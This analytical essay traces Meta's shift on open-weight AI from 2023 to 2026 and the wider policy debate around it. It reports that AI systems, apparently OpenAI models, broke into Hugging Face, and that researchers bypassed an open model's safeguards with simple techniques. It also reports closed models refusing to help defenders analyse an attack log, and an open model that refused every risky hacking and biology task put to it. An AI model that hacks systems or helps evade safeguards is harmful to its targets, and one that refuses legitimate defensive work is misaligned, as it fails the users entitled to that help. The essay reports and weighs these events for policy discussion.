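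Closed models had these abilities first, so the marginal risk of open models now depends less on their capabilities than on their safeguards. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of attempts, using simple techniques that failed against Anthropic's own protected models. Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in this result. AISI, which has no such interest, also reported that safeguards barely impeded its tests of recent open models. This evidence favours the critics, but none of these models came from Meta, so it also shows the limits of a protest aimed at one company.

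It is less clear whether greater ability has led to greater harm. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* describes an experiment from October 2026 in which GLM-5.3 turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users had received them, at roughly $1,000 each. A few weeks earlier, Nathan Lambert, who writes in favour of open models, had argued that the world would have been more or less fine even if Mythos Preview had been open from the start. At that point, more than a month after GLM-5.3's release, there was little public sign of damage from it. A wave of serious software flaws and reported hacks followed. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely stood by the argument but admitted to being nervous about it, and conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for a long and expensive period of repairs. Lambert also pointed out that an attack like the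 one on Firefox would need several further steps to harm anyone. A few weeks of experience can't settle the question.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

Supporters of open models can also cite a case from July 2026, when an AI system broke into Hugging Face. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes staff using an open model, GLM-5.2, to investigate the attack, although some accounts gave the impression that an open model fought it off. The company's monitoring system, which itself uses language models, had already detected the intrusion. Staff then wanted AI to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attacker to establish what it had touched. They first tried leading closed models, whose safeguards blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. They then ran GLM-5.2 on their own machines and finished in hours what would usually have taken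 days.

Hugging Face did not name the closed models, but *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* identifies them as Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face also did not know at first who the attacker was. The following week, OpenAI announced that two of its own models had carried out the attack (Sherman, 2026, *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*). The break-in was therefore not an example of the misuse of open weights, and keeping weights private had not prevented it.

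The incident is good evidence that open models can help defenders, and that refusals have a downside. David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's adviser on AI, drew a broader lesson. Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026) quotes him arguing that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones handle. Hugging Face was more careful, writing that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models", even though the company has a commercial interest in open models and its chief technology officer signed the 2023 statement.

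That caution was justified, because GLM-5.2's willingness to help would be as useful to a criminal as it was to Hugging Face. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, gave the model a series of risky hacking and biology tasks, and it refused none of them. Closed developers could reduce the problem by checking who their users are and relaxing the safeguards for known defenders. Even then, Hugging Face would have had to send the attacker's data, including stolen credentials, to another company during the attack, whereas using GLM-5.2 kept the data on Hugging Face's own machines.

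## How Meta's releases and its case for openness changed, 2023 to 2026

In December 2023, five months after the statement, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group of more than 50 companies, universities and research bodies that promised to collaborate on open AI. Its members included NASA, CERN, and three companies with people on Meta's July list of supporters: AMD, Intel and Hugging Face. The Alliance planned to build shared tools, including safety tests, but like the statement, it did not commit anyone to releasing model weights.

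On 23 July 2024 Meta released Llama 3.1, whose largest version had 405 billion weights, and Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. The essay called open source "necessary for a positive AI future", a broader claim than that of the 2023 signatories, who had endorsed opening only "today's" models. Zuckerberg argued that open models would be safer because more people could examine them, and that if AI spread widely, large institutions with more computing power could keep small bad actors in check. He also explained how openness served Meta's interests. Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he didn't want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. He wrote that Meta could afford to give its models away because selling access to them wasn't its business.

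Zuckerberg had already told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that Meta would stop releasing weights if its models' capabilities changed qualitatively and release no longer seemed responsible. Anyone who read only his July 2024 essay could easily have thought the policy was permanent.

A year later, in a letter about superintelligence (AI that surpasses human abilities), Zuckerberg cited new safety concerns and promised to be "careful about what we choose to open source". The Decoder took this to mean that Meta would probably not release its most advanced models. Meta was rebuilding its AI division at the time. It had paid $14 billion for a stake in Scale AI, largely to recruit Alexandr Wang, according to *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026). Wang, who had signed the 2023 statement as head of Scale AI, became Meta's chief AI officer.

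The new team released its first language model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026. It was the first major one whose weights Meta kept private. Danger alone is unlikely to explain that decision, because stronger closed models were already available. By Meta's own figures, which Constantin reports, Muse Spark scored 52 on an index where the leading models scored 57. Zuckerberg later hinted at a more ordinary explanation when he wrote that Meta would resume some open releases now that the new lab was "up and running".

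### The letter of July 2026

Meta had not released the weights of any Muse language model when it and 24 other organisations signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the immediate cause was Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model that came close to the best American ones. Shortly before the letter, there were also reports that parts of the Trump administration were considering restrictions on Chinese models. PPC Land, a trade publication on online advertising, counted 77 signatory organisations by 27 July, and Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 by 2 August. Microsoft's copy of the letter lists more than 270 by 3 August.

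Much of the letter is about economics. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or start-up build on an advanced model without training one or paying top prices for every task. They add that customers can keep their data on their own machines, adapt the model and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition between many developers lowers prices. These are the letter's least controversial arguments, and even its main opponent accepted most of them.

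On safety, the signatories go well beyond the 2023 statement, which never claimed that openness makes AI safer. They write that openness "may be one of the most important paths to AI safety and security". They argue that closed models can suffer break-ins, misuse and failures that outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. With open models, they say, many teams can look for weaknesses and develop safeguards, and defenders can use tools comparable to attackers'. The break-in at Hugging Face that month supports part of this argument, since closed models carried out the attack and an open one helped to investigate it.

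The signatories also concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because a developer loses control of a model after releasing it, and altered versions are hard to trace or reverse. The protesters outside Meta's office had said much the same in 2023. But the signatories ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms", which fits badly with their concession, because copies of a model will have spread by the time its harms are demonstrated.

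The letter's signatories also defend distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs, as a widely used and legitimate technique. They want narrow legal remedies for unlawful attempts to extract value from closed models. Distillation was in dispute at the time because, The Next Web reported, the White House had accused Moonshot, the maker of Kimi K3, of distilling Anthropic's Fable model. Defending the technique was something of a reversal for Meta, since the Llama 2 licence had banned using the model's output to improve other language models.

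In 2023 Meta collected individuals' names in praise of one product, whereas the 2026 letter came from organisations and was addressed to policymakers. The signatories asked for more computing power for start-ups and researchers, investment in shared datasets and testing tools, and no premature restrictions on open models. They included at least twelve firms that had people on the 2023 list. Andreessen Horowitz, Y Combinator, Nvidia, IBM and Hugging Face were among the first 25 signatories, and AMD, Intel, Scale, Zoom, Palo Alto Networks, Dropbox and DoorDash signed later. Qualcomm and Shopify, which also had people on the 2023 list, did not sign. Academics had made up about a third of that list, but no university signed the 2026 letter.

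Microsoft, Amazon, Google and OpenAI, which had no employees on the 2023 list, all signed the letter. OpenAI's signature is the most surprising because, two days before the letter's date, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) described OpenAI and Anthropic as warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models. A company could sign without releasing any weights of its own, which must have made it easier for closed developers to join.

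### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic was the only leading American developer that declined to sign, according to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026). On 27 July its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities.

Amodei's main fear was that an authoritarian government would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for military dominance or repression. Whether a model's weights are open makes no difference to this risk, since the most dangerous model might be one that a government trained in secret. Amodei also feared misuse in cyberattacks and biological attacks. He thought open models might well be riskier in this respect, for much the same reasons that Meta's critics gave in 2023. But forbidding American businesses to use Chinese models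 would do nothing to prevent such attacks, since those businesses are unlikely to carry them out.

He proposed keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, cracking down on industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agreed with the letter about access, competition and customers' control, but rejected its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He argued that in biology, a capable model might let someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while developing a defence would take years.

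This is a good objection because the balance between attack and defence probably differs between fields, and the signatories drew their arguments mostly from software. But mandatory testing could restrict open models more heavily than closed ones, because the tester of an open model has to anticipate what strangers will do with it after retraining it.

Anthropic had a lot to gain commercially. The Next Web observed that it was the only company in the argument that could point to a direct commercial injury, the alleged distillation of Fable, but added that this did not make its safety case wrong. The law firm Mishcon de Reya found the complaint about distillation hard to understand from an industry that had faced lawsuits for training on allegedly pirated books. That criticism has some force, but it does not address the biological argument.

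### Zuckerberg's essay and Muse Glimmer

On 10 August 2026 Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which proposed a "balance of power" as the basis of AI safety. He argued that one person with a superintelligent lawyer could win unfairly in court, but that justice would improve if everyone had one. He also argued that one person with superintelligent hacking abilities could break into almost anything, but that all systems would become more secure if everyone had those abilities. He told Axios that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks other people were discussing.

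The argument expands Zuckerberg's 2024 claim about large institutions and small bad actors. It works best where defenders can respond about as fast as attackers. In a lawsuit, both sides argue before a judge, but someone can release a virus without having to defeat an opponent first. Zuckerberg acknowledged that there are few precedents for judging biological risk. He proposed tighter control of physical materials and faster approval of treatments. He also wrote that Meta and others should adjust their strategy if harmful examples began to emerge, which would work for a hosted service but not for weights already released.

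His evidence on hacking was also slightly inaccurate. He wrote that Hugging Face had relied on open models to patch vulnerabilities, but the company described using one to analyse the attacker's log. Chan and Ortutay (2026) pointed out in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* that the essay appeared days after one of Meta's models had hacked another company.

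He suggested that developers give governments checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training, so that officials could use them to secure critical systems before the model's release. He opposed any policy that would delay American releases "even by a month". He also wanted fewer restrictions on American developers' training data and defended distillation on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe".

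This essay was less about open weights than the one from 2024. Zuckerberg mostly argued for giving everyone access to powerful AI, which Meta could do through free or cheap services without letting anyone download a model. He wrote that Meta still strongly supported open source, but promised to release only "some" open models.

The first, Muse Glimmer, came out the same day. It has 30 billion weights, and Meta distilled it from Muse Spark. Chan (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that it can run on a personal computer. Its licence, Apache 2.0, is a standard open-source licence with no limit on a user's size and no list of banned uses. Meta had dropped the restrictions that the Open Source Initiative objected to in 2023, at least for a small model.

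### Muse Wonder and Muse Spark Open

Meta was less decided about its larger models. When it released Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it would not say whether it would later release the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*.

On 12 October Meta released Muse Wonder, its strongest model, as a closed service for developers, and planned to use it in the paid tier of its Muse agent. Wang claimed that it matched ChatGPT and Claude on coding, financial and legal work. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) largely agreed that Meta had caught up, and ranked its new closed models behind only Anthropic's Opus 5.5 on traditional benchmarks.

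*Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) followed three days later. Meta said the new model has 816 billion weights but uses only 42 billion of them for each token, which makes it much faster to run than its full size suggests. Two connected Apple desktop computers can hold the whole model. Lambert agreed that it was the strongest American open model by some margin, but placed it behind China's GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3. He thought it was probably Muse Spark 1.2 with extra safety training, which would have lowered its score on an index of general ability by only about one point.

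The licence is much tighter than Muse Glimmer's. Lambert lists its conditions:

- Products that use the model must display "Built with Muse".
- A company that deploys it and earns more than $20 million a month across its whole business needs a separate licence from Meta.
- Users must accept a list of forbidden uses.
- The same terms cover the model's outputs and any models derived from it.

The revenue limit affects far more companies than the Llama 2 threshold of 700 million users did. The condition on outputs makes it unclear whether a developer can legally train another model on text from Muse Spark Open. That is awkward for Zuckerberg, who only two months earlier had defended learning from anything you can observe. Lambert expected many developers to ignore the licence and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

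### Meta's risk thresholds

Meta released Muse Spark Open after checking it against Meta's rules on catastrophic risk. The April 2026 version of these rules, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, covers chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control over AI. For each, Meta describes scenarios that could lead to catastrophe, such as a small group of low-skilled people making a biological weapon. It then tests how much a model would contribute to these scenarios, generally before adding safeguards, and assigns one of three levels.

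| Level | What the tests show | What Meta will do |
|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | The model could not contribute substantially to any of the scenarios | Release it, with safeguards that depend on the results and the type of release |
| High | Releasing the model could contribute substantially to a scenario | Release it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower |
| Critical | Developing the model further could contribute substantially, or releasing it could uniquely enable a scenario and safeguards can't prevent this | Restrict access to the weights, and continue development only if the risk is acceptable |

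For hacking, Meta starts with simple exercises, such as breaking into a single vulnerable machine, and gives the model ten attempts at each. A model that solves fewer than 75 per cent in every category is rated moderate or lower. Any other model is provisionally rated high until Meta has tested it on harder tasks, such as attacking a company-sized network without setting off standard alarms.

Before releasing weights, Meta also has to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and it trains the model further on dangerous subjects itself to estimate the most the model could do. This addresses the critics' point that anyone can remove safety training. The framework is also stricter in one respect than the usual marginal-risk test, because it compares a model with what people could do without general-purpose AI, so Meta can't excuse a dangerous release by pointing to a competitor's closed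 model.

The framework still leaves Meta a lot of discretion, because "substantially" has no fixed meaning. Some of its standards are also modest. In one example, a model above the moderate level should refuse or answer safely at least 80 per cent of the time on a biological weapons test, but only 40 per cent of the time when testers use common tricks to get around its safeguards.

In its October announcement, Meta wrote that Muse Spark Open had received additional safety training and "met the thresholds our framework requires for release". The announcement did not give the model's risk level before safeguards, though it referred readers to separate documentation for detailed results and promised a full report. That level matters because a model that started at moderate doesn't depend on its refusals, while the safety of one that started at high depends on safeguards that anyone who downloads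 the model can try to train away.

Under the April rules, either the chief AI officer or the director of alignment and risk approves a release. Wang therefore had authority over both building and approving the models. In his August essay, Zuckerberg promised to give Meta's "independent board of directors" the power to approve the safety criteria and to review whether each release meets them. This would be an improvement, since no single executive could then rewrite the criteria. But the board is Meta's own corporate board. Three of its members signed the 2023 statement, and Zuckerberg controls a majority of the votes that elect it. Meta didn't mention a board review when it announced Muse Spark Open.

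### Why Meta keeps its best model closed

In October, Wang said that Meta would generally keep the weights of its most powerful models private, citing "both safety and capabilities", according to Constantin (2026) in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*. He added that Meta intended to keep releasing good open models, and that the open models most of the world will use should be American. His position is compatible with the statement he signed in 2023, which covered only the models of that time.

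It isn't clear what he meant by "capabilities". He may have meant dangerous abilities, but then the word adds little to "safety". He may instead have meant that Meta wants to keep its technical lead.

Constantin thought Wang's policy was nearly the opposite of what Zuckerberg had said five weeks earlier, when he called it "quite dangerous" for rivals to train more advanced models and not release them. That comparison seems a little unfair, because Zuckerberg's complaint in the August essay was about companies that keep powerful models for their own use, and Meta does let customers use Muse Wonder. But the policy is a clear retreat from the 2024 essay.

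Constantin also argued that Meta's split between open and closed models suits the EU's AI Act, which exempts genuinely free and open models from some documentation requirements. This could explain Muse Glimmer, but it explains Muse Spark Open less well, because that model's licence is hardly free in that sense. The exemption also doesn't cover models that pose what the Act calls systemic risk.

Other critics saw commercial motives throughout. 404 Media wrote that Zuckerberg publishes essays like the one in August to serve his own company. Daly, in *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, called the essay "a capital expenditure plan in search of a philosophy". PPC Land noted that the essay never mentions advertising, which brought in $59.36 billion in a quarter and pays for Meta's computing. The omission proves little, but Meta's business model matters. In 2024 Zuckerberg could say that Meta gave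 its models away because it didn't sell access to them. By October 2026 Meta was selling access to models, including its best one.
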